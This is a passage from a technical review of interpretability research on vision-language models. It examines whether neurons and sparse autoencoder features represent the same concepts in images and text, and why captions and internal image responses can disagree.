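Here $\tilde{a}_n$ is the activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity between images $n$ and $m$, measured with a separate vision network. A score near 1 means the images that activate the feature are very alike. The team also showed people pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score 82.8% of the time, and always agreed when the two sets' scores differed by more than 0.8.

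The team compared neurons and features at five points in CLIP's image network. The best neuron scored 0.01 at each point. The best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had as many features as there were neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. Much of the improvement therefore comes from requiring few active features, rather than from having more features.

But these figures exaggerate the difference, because the score tends to be higher for neurons or features that are usually inactive. A neuron's activations typically spread over a wide range, so after rescaling, an average image still has a fairly high value and counts towards the score. Even if the neuron's top 100 images all showed parrots, its score could stay close to the average similarity of random images. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so only the images that activate it count. A feature that activated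 on two nearly identical photographs and nothing else would score close to 1.

Stricter limits on the number of active features made the features purer but left out more of the model's information. The SAE accounted for 31.3% of the variation in CLIP's vectors with one active feature per image, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. A concept could therefore look absent from the dictionary because it was in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

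### One concept, two features

A feature that picks out horses in photographs might not respond to the word "horse". To study both images and text, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the final vectors that CLIP and three other models produce for COCO images and captions. CLIP's image and text networks output vectors in the same space, so an SAE feature there, unlike a neuron in either network, can respond to both a photograph and a typed sentence.

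The team measured how much of each feature's activation comes from images:

$$\text{modality score}_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_k]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_k] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_k]}$$

A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, and 0 means that only text does. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1. Giving more weight to the features with the highest average activation made the split even clearer.

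This is surprising, because CLIP can match a photograph of a horse with a sentence about one. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that pairs of features act as bridges between the two sides. A bridge consists of an image feature $i$ and a text feature $j$ that are often active on matching photographs and captions and that point in similar directions:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}} z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

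Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' decoder directions. CLIP compares an image with a caption by how closely their vectors align. If we leave out the fixed vector $b$, each $B_{ij}$ is the average amount that one pair of features adds to the dot product of a matching image and caption. One image feature for surfboards has bridges to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. If we checked the surfboard feature alone, we would conclude that it has no text response, although the model connects it to the right words.

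The SAE itself also causes some of the split. The team tried to use each feature's direction to tell image vectors from text vectors. For many features this worked little better than guessing, even though each feature was active almost exclusively on images or almost exclusively on text. This can happen because the SAE sets all but the highest scores to zero. Suppose a horse feature typically scores 3 on photographs of horses and 2 on captions about horses, and the cutoff is 2.5. The feature will usually be active only on the photographs, so it will count as an image feature even though the captions also contain its direction.

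The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. When the team trained five SAEs on the same vectors from different random starting points, the average similarity between matched features was only 0.16. For the 512 most used features, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation, it was 0.92. Features for rare things, such as yaks, were much less stable. A researcher might therefore find a yak feature that responds to both images and text in one SAE but not in another, even though the model is the same.

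### Testing whether a concept is shared

If ordinary training hides shared concepts, a different kind of training might reveal them. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from the assumption that a shared concept should have equal energy in both modalities, meaning the same mean squared activation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}\big[z_k^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\big[z_k^2\big]$$

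To encourage this, they add a small term to the SAE's training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{SAE}} - \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^{\text{image}} \cdot z_i^{\text{text}}$$

The sum runs over $n$ matching pairs of images and captions, with each set of activations scaled to length 1. The loss falls when a photograph and its caption activate the same features. The weight $\beta$ is about 0.0001, so that the term doesn't worsen the reconstruction.

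The team first tried this on artificial vectors, choosing in advance which concepts the two sides shared. When shared concepts had the same direction on both sides, the ordinary SAE recovered the true pattern of activations with an accuracy of 0.29, and the aligned SAE with 0.52. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the extra term did not seem to create false agreement. This is good evidence that an ordinary SAE can miss a shared concept, although the aligned SAE's score of 0.52 is also far from perfect.

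They then trained both kinds of SAE on six models of the CLIP type. The aligned SAEs reconstructed the vectors almost as well as the others. The share of variation that the SAE accounted for fell from 0.859 to 0.837 in the smaller of the two CLIP models and barely changed in the other five models. The team also measured the ratio between how much of the image-caption match came from features active on both images and captions and how much came from features active on only one. This ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23 in the smaller CLIP model and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the other five. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe a rise of more than tenfold across the models, but their figures show this only for the smaller CLIP model.

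Any rise in this ratio is partly a direct result of the new training term, which rewards the SAE for activating the same features on an image and its caption. A more convincing test was to delete all the single-modality features and check whether the remaining vectors could still match images with captions. Recall fell by 0.021 or less in five of the six models. In the smaller CLIP model it fell by 0.125, compared with 0.224 for the ordinary SAE. So matching depends mostly on the shared features, while single-modality features often represent things like badly cropped pictures or patterns of names in text.

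Equal energy is still an imperfect sign of a shared concept, because people leave things out of captions. Many photographs show grass but few captions mention it, so a feature that represented grass perfectly in both images and captions could have much more energy in images. Equal energy could also be a coincidence, for example if a feature responded to horses in images and to food in captions. The training term makes such coincidences somewhat less likely by comparing each image with its own caption.

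### Different directions for the same concept

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that the split between image and text features also reflects a real property of the models. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors from four CLIP-type models. They then matched image features with text features whose activations rise and fall together across pairs of photographs and captions.

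For baseball in CLIP, the two features had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair for policemen had a distance of 0.50, or 60 degrees. Pairs with higher correlations tended to be closer together, but even those with correlations of at least 0.8 did not generally point in the same direction.

We can work out what it would cost an SAE to use a single feature for baseball. Its best choice would be a direction halfway between the two. Since the cosine of the angle between them is 0.58, this direction would capture

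$$\frac{1 + 0.58}{2} = 0.79$$

of the squared length of each. The other 21% would be a reconstruction error whenever the feature was used, and an SAE with features to spare can avoid it by keeping two. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this. When concepts are rare and the SAE has at least two features available per concept, giving the image and text directions a feature each brings the reconstruction error close to its minimum.

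On this account, forcing the features to agree makes the reconstruction worse. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the two SAEs separate and pair their features afterwards, and they report that this improves reconstruction, retrieval and steering. The losses that Dhimoïla and colleagues measured were small, though, so sharing features seems to do little harm in practice, at least with a weak training term.

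The measured angles probably overstate the difference somewhat, because they compare features from two separately trained SAEs. Such SAEs can disagree even when they learn from the same vectors, as the experiment with five random starting points showed. A useful baseline would be the angle between matching features in two SAEs that both learned from images. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that two features represent the same concept, because a feature for baseball players in photographs would correlate with one for the word "bat".

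If an SAE has separate image and text features for "horse", the model may have two directions for horses, or it may have one that the SAE failed to use for both images and text. Inspecting the dictionary can't settle which is true, but retraining the SAE with an alignment term gives a better indication. If the two features merge and reconstruction barely gets worse, the split was probably due mostly to how the SAE was trained.

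### Features in models that write text

In LLaVA-NeXT, which does write text, image patches and words pass through the same language model layers, so a single SAE can encode both at the same layer. Lanza and colleagues examined the first 5,000 features of an SAE at the 24th layer. They had another model describe each feature twice, once from its top-activating images and once from its top-activating text, and measured how similar the descriptions were.

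They classed 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, so multimodal features made up 4.6% of those with a label. The remaining 2,107 presumably had no clear description. One multimodal feature responds to pictures of breakfast food and to words such as "eggs", "bacon" and "sausages".

The count depends on the similarity threshold, which the team varied for 249 features, apparently those with a description on each side:

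| Similarity required | Features counted as multimodal | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 223 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 132 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 23 | 9% |

The team chose a threshold of 0.8 as a compromise. They classed any feature below it as textual or visual, depending on which description fit better, so over 100 of those features probably respond to both text and images. The count of multimodal features also depends on the dataset. Among the first 1,000 features, the method found 19 with the team's main dataset but only 9 with questions about COCO images.

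The descriptions may also agree too easily because the model that wrote them saw both the images and the text. It was instructed to use the text only "marginally" when describing images, and to ignore the images unless absolutely necessary when describing text, but it's hard to know how well it complied. A language model without access to images later checked the text descriptions against new sentences and scored about as well as in earlier studies of text-only SAEs. This suggests that the text descriptions are accurate, but the test didn't cover the image descriptions or show that the two sets are independent.

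Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, kept the image and text evidence more separate. They trained SAEs on four layers of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. One model described the image regions that activated each feature. A language model then summarised these descriptions and the text examples separately, and judged whether the two summaries matched. With an ordinary SAE, 66% to 77% of features had both an image summary and a text summary, but the summaries matched for only about 30% of these.

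Some SAE features respond to unrelated concepts in images and text. One responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text, and another responds to city skylines in images and to descriptions of Pomeranian dogs in text. Both come from the team's improved SAE, so even a method designed to produce coherent features can combine unrelated concepts in one feature. Other features match, including one that responds to pictures of dogs and to the words "dog" and "puppy".

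A feature can also seem to respond to different concepts in images and text because the description of its images failed. One feature responds to the words "Big Ben" and to pictures that the team's method described as a tall, ornate clock tower with a pointed spire. When the team prompted a single model to summarise the images directly, the summary was that they had no common characteristic. At layer 5, the direct approach produced a usable summary for 66.4% of features, compared with 98.8% for the team's method.

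Liao and colleagues suspected that ordinary SAEs work poorly on images because they process each patch separately. A feature for a park bench may also activate on patches of grass. The structured SAE groups patches into regions based on the model's attention and the distance between patches. Its training then discourages a feature from activating in many regions and encourages the patches within a region to share a few features.

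At layer 15, this raised the monosemanticity score of the multimodal features from 0.492 to 0.518 for images, and from 0.869 to 0.881 for text. The score is an average similarity, so text may score much higher because short captions are more alike than photographs, rather than because the features are much purer in text. The features also covered the regions more accurately, which was expected because the training had used regions made in the same way.

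The share of matching summaries rose too, but fewer features had summaries on both sides. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all described features that match across image and text. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for the ordinary SAE and the second for the structured one:

| Layer | Features with both summaries | Matching, among those | Matching, among all described features |
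|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

The structured SAE improved agreement among the features that respond to both images and text, but in three of the four layers a smaller share of all features agreed. At layer 15, most features became purely visual. The new training may have separated some accidental mixtures, such as the pug and the umpire, but it may also have split concepts that the model shares across images and text.

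About 5.5% of the neurons in LLaVA 1.5 were clearly multimodal in the sorting experiment described earlier, close to the 4.6% that Lanza and colleagues found for SAE features. But the test for features was stricter. Neurons only had to be active on both images and text, while features also needed matching descriptions. The model and data also differed, so a fair comparison would apply the same test to the neurons and SAE features of one layer.

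Features can also respond to one concept in several written forms. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature that activates on the eyes of a face drawn with typed characters, on eyes in SVG code (which describes a drawing in text), and on eyes in ordinary prose in several languages (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025, in *Circuits Updates*). The results in that collection are presented as preliminary. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes the researchers' summary, which also mentions features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats. The drawings reached the model as text, so these findings show agreement between different kinds of text but do not show whether the features would respond to a photograph.

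Another option is to build agreement into a captioning system from the start. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, connected a vision network to a language model through a shared set of sparse features. Sharing features doesn't ensure that each one means the same thing in images and text, so they also trained each feature to rise and fall together on images and their captions. On COCO, 9.1% of the system's captions mentioned an object that wasn't there, compared with 11.3% for the best alternative they tested. The system differs from the alternatives in other ways too, so the matched features may not explain the improvement. And because the features were trained to agree, the result doesn't show whether ordinary captioning models have such features.

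### Changing an image feature and reading the output

The experiments so far compare what activates a feature in images with what activates it in text that a model reads. Pach and colleagues instead changed image features and looked at what LLaVA wrote. They placed an SAE inside the vision encoder, before the projector, and set one feature $k$ to a chosen value $\alpha$ at every image patch $i$:

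$$\hat{a}_i^{\,j} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } j = k \\ a_i^{\,j} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The SAE then turned these activations back into patch vectors, which went through the projector to the language model as usual. The team didn't change the language model.

In one example, LLaVA received a blank white image and a request for a short love poem. As the activation of a feature for pencils was raised, the poem first took on the attributes of a pencil and eventually was only about pencils. In another, the activation of a feature for knives was lowered while LLaVA described a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries. The model first mistook the knives for wooden utensils and then left them out, but kept describing the board and the strawberries.

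Of the SAE experiments, this one comes closest to addressing this report's question. The team identified each feature's concept from the images that activate it most, without using the caption, the vocabulary or the feature's response to text, and then checked whether the feature affected the words the model generated. Most of the neuron experiments instead started from a word in the caption, which partly guaranteed a match between image and text.

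To measure how often this works, the team tested 100 features. For insertion, they raised each feature while LLaVA responded to ten unrelated requests, such as inventing a new holiday. For suppression, they gave the feature a negative value while LLaVA described images. Another language model judged the results. The team also tried difference-in-means, a common steering method that adds or subtracts the average difference between two sets of activations:

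| Result | SAE feature | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| Concept inserted | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Original request still followed | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Concept removed | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The SAE features were no better at adding a concept to the text or removing it, but they did much less damage to everything else. We would expect this from a direction that contains fewer unrelated concepts. The result does not show that SAE features steer better than neurons, because they were compared with another kind of direction, not with neurons.

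The team also set one feature to 100 and asked LLaVA to name what was in an image in exactly one word. They used CLIP to compare the word with the images that most strongly activate the feature. With a blank image, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283, so steering moved the answers from about 28% to about 76% of the way between those two scores. The rise was similar with ordinary photographs.

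These are percentages of generated texts, so we can't infer from them what share of the features work. An insertion rate of 48.7% could mean that about half of the features nearly always insert their concept, or that most of them do so about half of the time. In the first case, many image features would have no matching effect on the generated text. In the second, most would have one, but it would be weak.

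The changes were also much larger than any that happen naturally. When a photograph shows a knife, the knife feature is active on some of the patches, but the experiment changed it on all of them. SAE activations can't normally be negative, so a negative value both removes the knife feature and adds the opposite direction, which might suppress the word even if the feature contributes little to ordinary captions. Setting the feature to zero on photographs that show knives would better test what it normally does.

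Lanza and colleagues tried something similar inside the language model. They asked LLaVA-NeXT for a story about a person and set one textual, one visual and one multimodal feature in turn to nearly 20 times the average activation. The multimodal feature seemed to change the story most, particularly when the model was also given an image. They tested only one feature of each type, so the difference might come from the particular features rather than their types.

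Even when steering works, the generated text can be less specific than the images that activate the feature. Pach and colleagues describe a golden retriever feature that can make LLaVA write about dogs of any kind. They suggest that the language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the SAE does, or may not be perfectly aligned with the vision encoder. They also note that steering some features that detect a concept in images has no clear effect on the output.

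## Why would a neuron's image response and the caption come apart?

A horse neuron can be active or inactive on a photograph, and the word "horse" can be in the caption or missing from it. This gives four cases:

| Neuron on the photograph | "Horse" in the caption | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | The neuron helped to produce the word, or other neurons produced it |
| Active | No | The caption left the horse out, the model failed to use what it had detected, or the neuron promotes other words |
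| Inactive | Yes | Other neurons detected the horse, or the model added a horse that isn't there |
| Inactive | No | The photograph has no horse, or the model missed it |

Counting how often the neuron and the caption agree can be misleading. Suppose that among 1,000 photographs, the neuron responds and the caption mentions a horse in 20, only the neuron responds in 20, only the caption mentions a horse in 20, and neither happens in 940. The two agree on 96% of the photographs, mainly because horses are rare, but the caption mentions a horse only half of the time when the neuron is active.

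The table compares the neuron with the caption, not with the photograph. If a horse neuron is active on a photograph of a cow and the caption describes the cow as a horse, the two are consistent, although both are wrong.

### Captions leave things out

A caption can name only a small part of what a model detects. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs that contain over 17 objects on average, while a caption such as "a man and his horse" names two. A neuron can therefore respond correctly to an object that the caption doesn't mention.

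A researcher can test whether the model missed an object or just didn't mention it by asking about the object directly. For example, if a caption leaves out a horse, the researcher can show the model the same photograph and ask, "Is there a horse in this image?" A yes suggests that the model detected the horse but didn't mention it.

Veikherman and colleagues point out that in most current models the image comes before the question, so the question can't change how neurons respond at the image patches. If the model leaves the horse out of its caption but answers yes when asked whether there is one, the difference must arise at later positions.

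Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, used both a request for a description and a yes/no question. They chose photographs with a small object that the model could identify, and kept only those where it failed once noise covered the object. This makes it less likely that the model was guessing from the scene. They then replaced the vectors of some patches with an average vector and recorded how often the object's name disappeared from the description and how often a yes became a no:

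| Patches replaced | LLaVA 1.5: name lost | LLaVA 1.5: yes became no | LLaVA-Phi: name lost | LLaVA-Phi: yes became no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 random patches | 24% | 0% | 21% | 2% |
| The object's patches | 33% | 15% | 47% | 28% |
| The object's patches and their neighbours | 72% | 51% | 83% | 86% |

Replacing 250 of LLaVA 1.5's 576 patches at random removed the object from about a quarter of the descriptions. The model still answered yes every time it was asked whether the object was in the image, so it seems to have detected the object without mentioning it. When the object's own patches and their neighbours were gone, the models often answered no to that question, which suggests that they no longer detected the object.

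The percentages for LLaVA 1.5 are less precise than they look, because they appear to come from only about 40 photographs. Neo and colleagues also counted an object as named only if its exact name appeared, so if the model switched from "couch" to "sofa", they would count the object as missing.

The question also has weaknesses. It contains the word "horse", which may itself make the model more likely to say yes. In a study described below, five models said yes to between 12.6% and 15.9% of questions about plausible but absent objects. Researchers therefore need to ask about absent objects as a control. *CAI* (2025) also reports that some attention heads, the units that move information between positions, behave differently when a model writes a caption than when it answers other questions. A yes shows that the information was available to the model, but not that the model would have used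 it in a caption.

### The model detects something but doesn't use it

A model sometimes answers a direct question incorrectly even though its image patches contain the right answer. Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. When a model called a red traffic light green, for example, the researchers checked whether the patches showing the light still contained evidence for "red".

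They used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from inside the model by the unembedding matrix to see which words it makes more likely. At each patch and layer, they calculated what share of the competing colour words ranked below "red". A simple classifier combined these scores across layers to test for evidence of "red", and another tested for evidence of the traffic light.

The classifiers found both kinds of evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since classifiers make mistakes, the team also derived a lower bound on the true share $\mu$ of errors with unused evidence:

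$$\mu \geq 1 - \frac{m}{m_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $m$ is the share of errors in which the classifiers miss at least one kind of evidence, and $m_{\text{noise}}$ is the same share after the team adds noise to the object. For LLaVA, $m$ is 0.156 and the bound is 77.5%, which implies $m_{\text{noise}}$ is about 0.69. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

The bound assumes that the classifiers fail to find evidence at least as often when it is truly absent as when the object is noisy. This assumption could fail if the classifiers rely on associations. For example, a classifier might find evidence for "yellow" in the patches of a banana because of the banana's shape, even if the model had not encoded its colour.

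To test the diagnosis, the team increased the model's attention to the object's patches. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifiers had found evidence and 12% of the others. The classifiers seem to identify errors that are easier to fix, but more attention to the object left most errors uncorrected.

A "red" neuron could therefore respond correctly to the traffic light while the model writes "green". The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the classifiers use whole vectors rather than individual neurons. It also tested answers about attributes, and a model that fails to use its information about colour may do better at naming objects.

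### The caption adds an object

Object hallucination is the opposite error, in which a model describes an object that isn't in the image. For example, a kitchen makes the word "microwave" likely, so a model may mention a microwave even when the image doesn't show one.

A popular explanation is that the model attends too little to the image and relies on context instead. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) measures this with a visual attention ratio, which is higher when the image contributed more to a word. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of measure separates real objects from hallucinated ones. *AdaIAT* (2026) found that words for real objects typically get 1 to 1.5 times as much image attention as words for hallucinated ones. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic difference in LLaVA 1.5's descriptions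 of 500 COCO images.

Part of the disagreement may arise because Wang, Yang and colleagues averaged only over layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image is highest. Whichever layers are used, the amount of attention shows how strongly a word draws on the image patches, but not what those patches contain.

Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore applied the logit lens to the patches that received the most attention. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the logit lens ranked word fragments such as "suit" and "lug" highly for these patches. When the model hallucinated a mobile phone, the patches showed a blurry part of the ground, and the logit lens did not rank the phone's name highly.

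The team then masked the most attended patches and had the model describe the image again. The hallucinated object disappeared from the description in about two-thirds of cases. The team attributes these errors to visual uncertainty, as when a round, ceramic-looking area leads the model to mention a bowl. In the other third, the object remained and attention moved to other patches, which the team attributes to context, as with the microwave. The split would be easier to interpret if we knew how often masking random patches of the same size also removes the object, because any change to the image can alter the description.

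These two kinds of hallucination probably belong in different rows of the table. If a blurry patch activates a phone neuron, the neuron's response matches the caption, and the mistake is in detection. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) supports this possibility. It traces hallucinations mainly to SAE features, which it calls neurons, that represent specific visual concepts and either activate when they shouldn't or are disrupted by noise. But if the word comes from context, the phone neuron may never respond to the image.

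Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the parts of five models that cause such errors. They asked about absent objects that often occur with the objects in the image. The team first ran the model normally, then added enough noise to the image vectors to reduce its accuracy to chance. They then repeated the noisy run with one component's output restored to its normal value. The effect of component $C$ is

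$$\text{IE}(C) = \Delta_{\text{restored}}(C) - \Delta_{\text{noisy}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Each component is a whole attention or feed-forward layer, so the method can't single out neurons.

In each model, the team found a group of components whose effect was more favourable on correct answers than on hallucinations. Between 61% and 83% of these components' effects were positive on correct answers, compared with only 21% to 33% on hallucinations, where most effects favoured the wrong answer. Part of this reversal follows from the method. When a model hallucinates, its normal run favours "yes", so restoring almost any influential component from that run should bring back some of that preference.

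The result still suggests that the image contributes to the error, since the normal and noisy runs differ only in the image vectors. It does not show which part of the image is responsible. A blurry object or the kitchen around it could have misled the model. Weakening the components that were more influential during hallucinations reduced these errors by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

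Reducing hallucinations can also make a model leave out real objects. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) modified 32 attention heads whose attention to the image drops around hallucinated words and whose removal changes the probability of those words. On 400 COCO images, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37% to 23%, but object recall, the share of objects in the images that the captions mention, also fell from 78% to 70%. A method that reduces hallucinations could therefore remove both words that no neuron supports and words for objects that neurons had detected correctly.

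### Other neurons carry the concept

A correct caption can include a word even if the neuron being studied did not respond. The model may have several neurons for horses, and this one might respond only to horses seen from the side. Liu and colleagues found signs of such redundancy among larger components. When they restored a whole group together, the effect averaged 32% of the sum of the separate effects, ignoring their signs. But components with opposite effects would also cancel out when restored together, so this figure probably overstates the redundancy.

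The neurons that respond at the image patches may also differ from the neurons that produce the word in the caption, as the attribution methods' disagreement about layers suggested. Attention has to carry the information between them.

To see when attention moves the information, Neo and colleagues blocked it in different layers of LLaVA 1.5. They used 100 photographs with questions such as "What is on the bed?" and stopped the last position from receiving information directly from the object's patches and their neighbours. The model's performance, as a share of its performance without blocking, was:

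| Layers blocked | Relative performance |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.00 |
| 5–14 | 0.99 |
| 11–20 | 0.90 |
| 15–24 | 0.82 |
| 21–31 | 0.89 |
| All | 0.67 |

The direct route matters most in the middle-to-late layers, but the model kept two-thirds of its performance even with this route blocked everywhere. Some of the information must travel by other routes, perhaps through other patches or the words of the question. Blocking attention from the rest of the image to the last position had the largest effect in the first ten layers, where it reduced relative performance to 0.88. So a horse neuron can be active at the patches even if its contribution never reaches the last position directly.

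### When does image content become readable as words?

In LLaVA 1.5, the patches that show an object are most readable in the late layers of the language model. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to 170 COCO images with large objects and counted the object patches for which the object's name ranked above every other word. On average, this count peaked at layer 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL, another vision-language model, it peaked at layer 25.1 out of 29.

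Even in the best layer, the correct name ranked first for only 23.7% of the object's patches in LLaVA 1.5 and 6.5% in Qwen2-VL. But a patch can be readable without favouring the object's name. On a patterned sweater, some patches favoured the fragment "swe", while others favoured "diam" (presumably for "diamond") or "cross", which describe the pattern.

The logit lens may also miss content in early layers, because it compares vectors with the model's output vocabulary. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) argue that only later layers represent content in terms of that vocabulary. They used SAEs instead, because an SAE trained on a given layer can detect that layer's own features. They joined CLIP's image network to the language model Gemma 2 with a linear projector and trained only the projector. Since Gemma's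 weights didn't change, they could still use existing SAEs trained on its text activations.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how accurately these SAEs reconstructed the vectors at the image patches and how many features this took. For 1,000 examples, they also had GPT-4o judge whether the descriptions of the three most active features matched anything in the image. All three measures levelled off at around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the image vectors fitted Gemma's text features poorly. Because the SAEs were trained on text, this shows that the image information was in a form they had not been trained on, not that it was missing.

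The method for reading the vectors matters too. *LatentLens* (2026) describes a simpler alternative to the logit lens, which is to compare an image vector with the vectors the language model uses for its input words. Schwettmann and colleagues used this kind of comparison when they found that the projected vectors in GPT-J didn't correspond to sensible words.

A picture may not turn into words at any single layer. Veikherman and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer and found strong evidence about materials in Qwen2.5-VL's early layers, while evidence about colours and objects rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA-1.6, evidence about objects increased more gradually.

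In LLaVA 1.5, the patches seem to become most readable after the model has used much of their information. Blocking attention had the largest effect in layers 15 to 24, but the logit lens worked best at around layer 26. A horse neuron in layer 10 may contribute information that later layers use before the logit lens can read it as "horse". Not finding the word at the neuron's layer is therefore not good evidence that the neuron has no effect on the caption.

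### Different circuits for pictures and text

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested whether models use the same neurons and attention heads to answer the same question about a picture and about a text. In one task, the model counted objects in an image or words in a list. Other tasks involved arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. For the image and text versions of each task, the team estimated how much every neuron and attention head contributed to the answer, then kept the smallest set, called a circuit, that preserved over 80% of the model's performance.

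On average, the picture and text circuits in three models shared only 18% of their components. Overlap was measured as intersection over union, adjusted so that random circuits score 0 and identical circuits score 1. The score was close to 0 for components that process the picture or the text itself, 0.12 for those that process the question, and 0.38 for those at the last position, where the model produces the answer.

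The team then swapped parts between the picture and text circuits. Each circuit worked almost as well with the other's components for the question or the answer, so different components can do much the same job. But when the team swapped the components that process the picture or text itself, the circuits performed no better than with random components.

These results help explain why a neuron that responds to horse patches may not respond to the typed word "horse", even if the model can write about both. The neurons that process the input differ almost completely between images and text, while those that produce the answer overlap somewhat more. Gemma 3, one of the three models, saw images throughout its language model's training, so adding images to a finished language model isn't the only cause of separate circuits. Separate circuits also fit the finding that SAEs can learn separate image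 and text directions for one concept.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that image vectors become more similar to the corresponding text vectors in later layers, mostly after the model has moved the information elsewhere. They copied these later image vectors back into earlier layers and ran the model again, so that it could use them sooner. Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. Doing the same with text prompts usually helped less, so the gain probably doesn't come only from the extra computation. But they chose the best pair of layers for each task, and most of the gap remained, so late alignment is at most part of the explanation.

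### Hub neurons

Some units may connect images and text without representing any particular concept. He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, looked for such units by measuring which activations rise and fall together. They use "neuron" for one number in a layer's running vector, rather than for a unit in a feed-forward layer. For each image and question, they calculated the correlation $W_{ij}$ between every pair of these numbers across all image and text positions, and added up each one's correlations:

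$$d_i = \sum_j |W_{ij}|$$

The top 1% in each layer are hubs. He and colleagues conclude that the connection between images and text concentrates in a few hubs as depth increases. In their measurements, the correlation between image and text positions does rise with depth, but the hubs recur most reliably across inputs in the middle layers rather than the last ones.

Setting the hubs to zero reduced accuracy on questions about colour and counting more than removing the same number of random or highly active units did. The effect was strongest at layer 11 in InternVL3-1B but at layer 0 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the language model has barely begun to combine the image with the text. So a hub can be important for reasons other than connecting image and text.

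The same hubs appear for many different inputs, so they are unlikely to represent horses or any other single object. They could still affect whether a horse neuron's signal reaches the caption. If damaging a hub removed the word "horse" from the caption, the horse neuron might still be working normally.

### Tests that separate the causes

Each cause would produce a different result when a researcher changes the image, the question or the neuron. Tests that compare a word's probability should keep the earlier words of the caption fixed.

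| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The caption left the horse out | Ask whether there is a horse, and ask about absent animals as a control | Yes for the horse, no for the others |
| The model failed to use its evidence | Look for evidence of a horse at the patches, then increase attention to them | The evidence is present, and the word appears with more attention |
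| The neuron promotes other words | Raise the neuron's activation at the patches | "Saddle" becomes more likely, but "horse" does not |
| The neuron is polysemantic and responded to something else | Mask the horse, then the rest of the image | The response disappears only when the other object does |
| Context supplied the word | Mask the patches that receive the most attention, then remove the whole image | The word stays likely after both changes |
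| The model misread part of the image | Mask that part, then random parts of the same size | The word disappears only in the first case |
| Other neurons detected the horse | Ablate the chosen neuron, then remove the horse from the image | Only removing the horse makes the word less likely |
| The damage affected a hub | Repeat the ablation with images of unrelated objects | Their names become less likely too |

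Removing a photograph of a kitchen may make the model less likely to write "microwave" even if it never detected anything like one, because the rest of the kitchen also provides context for the word. A better test would be to replace the kitchen with another room and leave the area that may have been mistaken for a microwave unchanged. The model probably inferred the word from the scene if "microwave" disappears from the caption, and probably misread that area if the word remains.

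## What would inconsistency imply for reading a model's internal states?

Researchers often label a neuron from one kind of example, such as photographs, and then use the label to interpret the neuron wherever it is active. If the neuron is inconsistent, the label may describe the photographs correctly and still mislead us about what the model is doing when it writes. The same problem arises when researchers derive a detector or a steering direction from text and apply it to images. Steering directions sometimes work on images too, depending on the model and the concept, but there is much less evidence that detectors do.

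### From a label to a claim about the model

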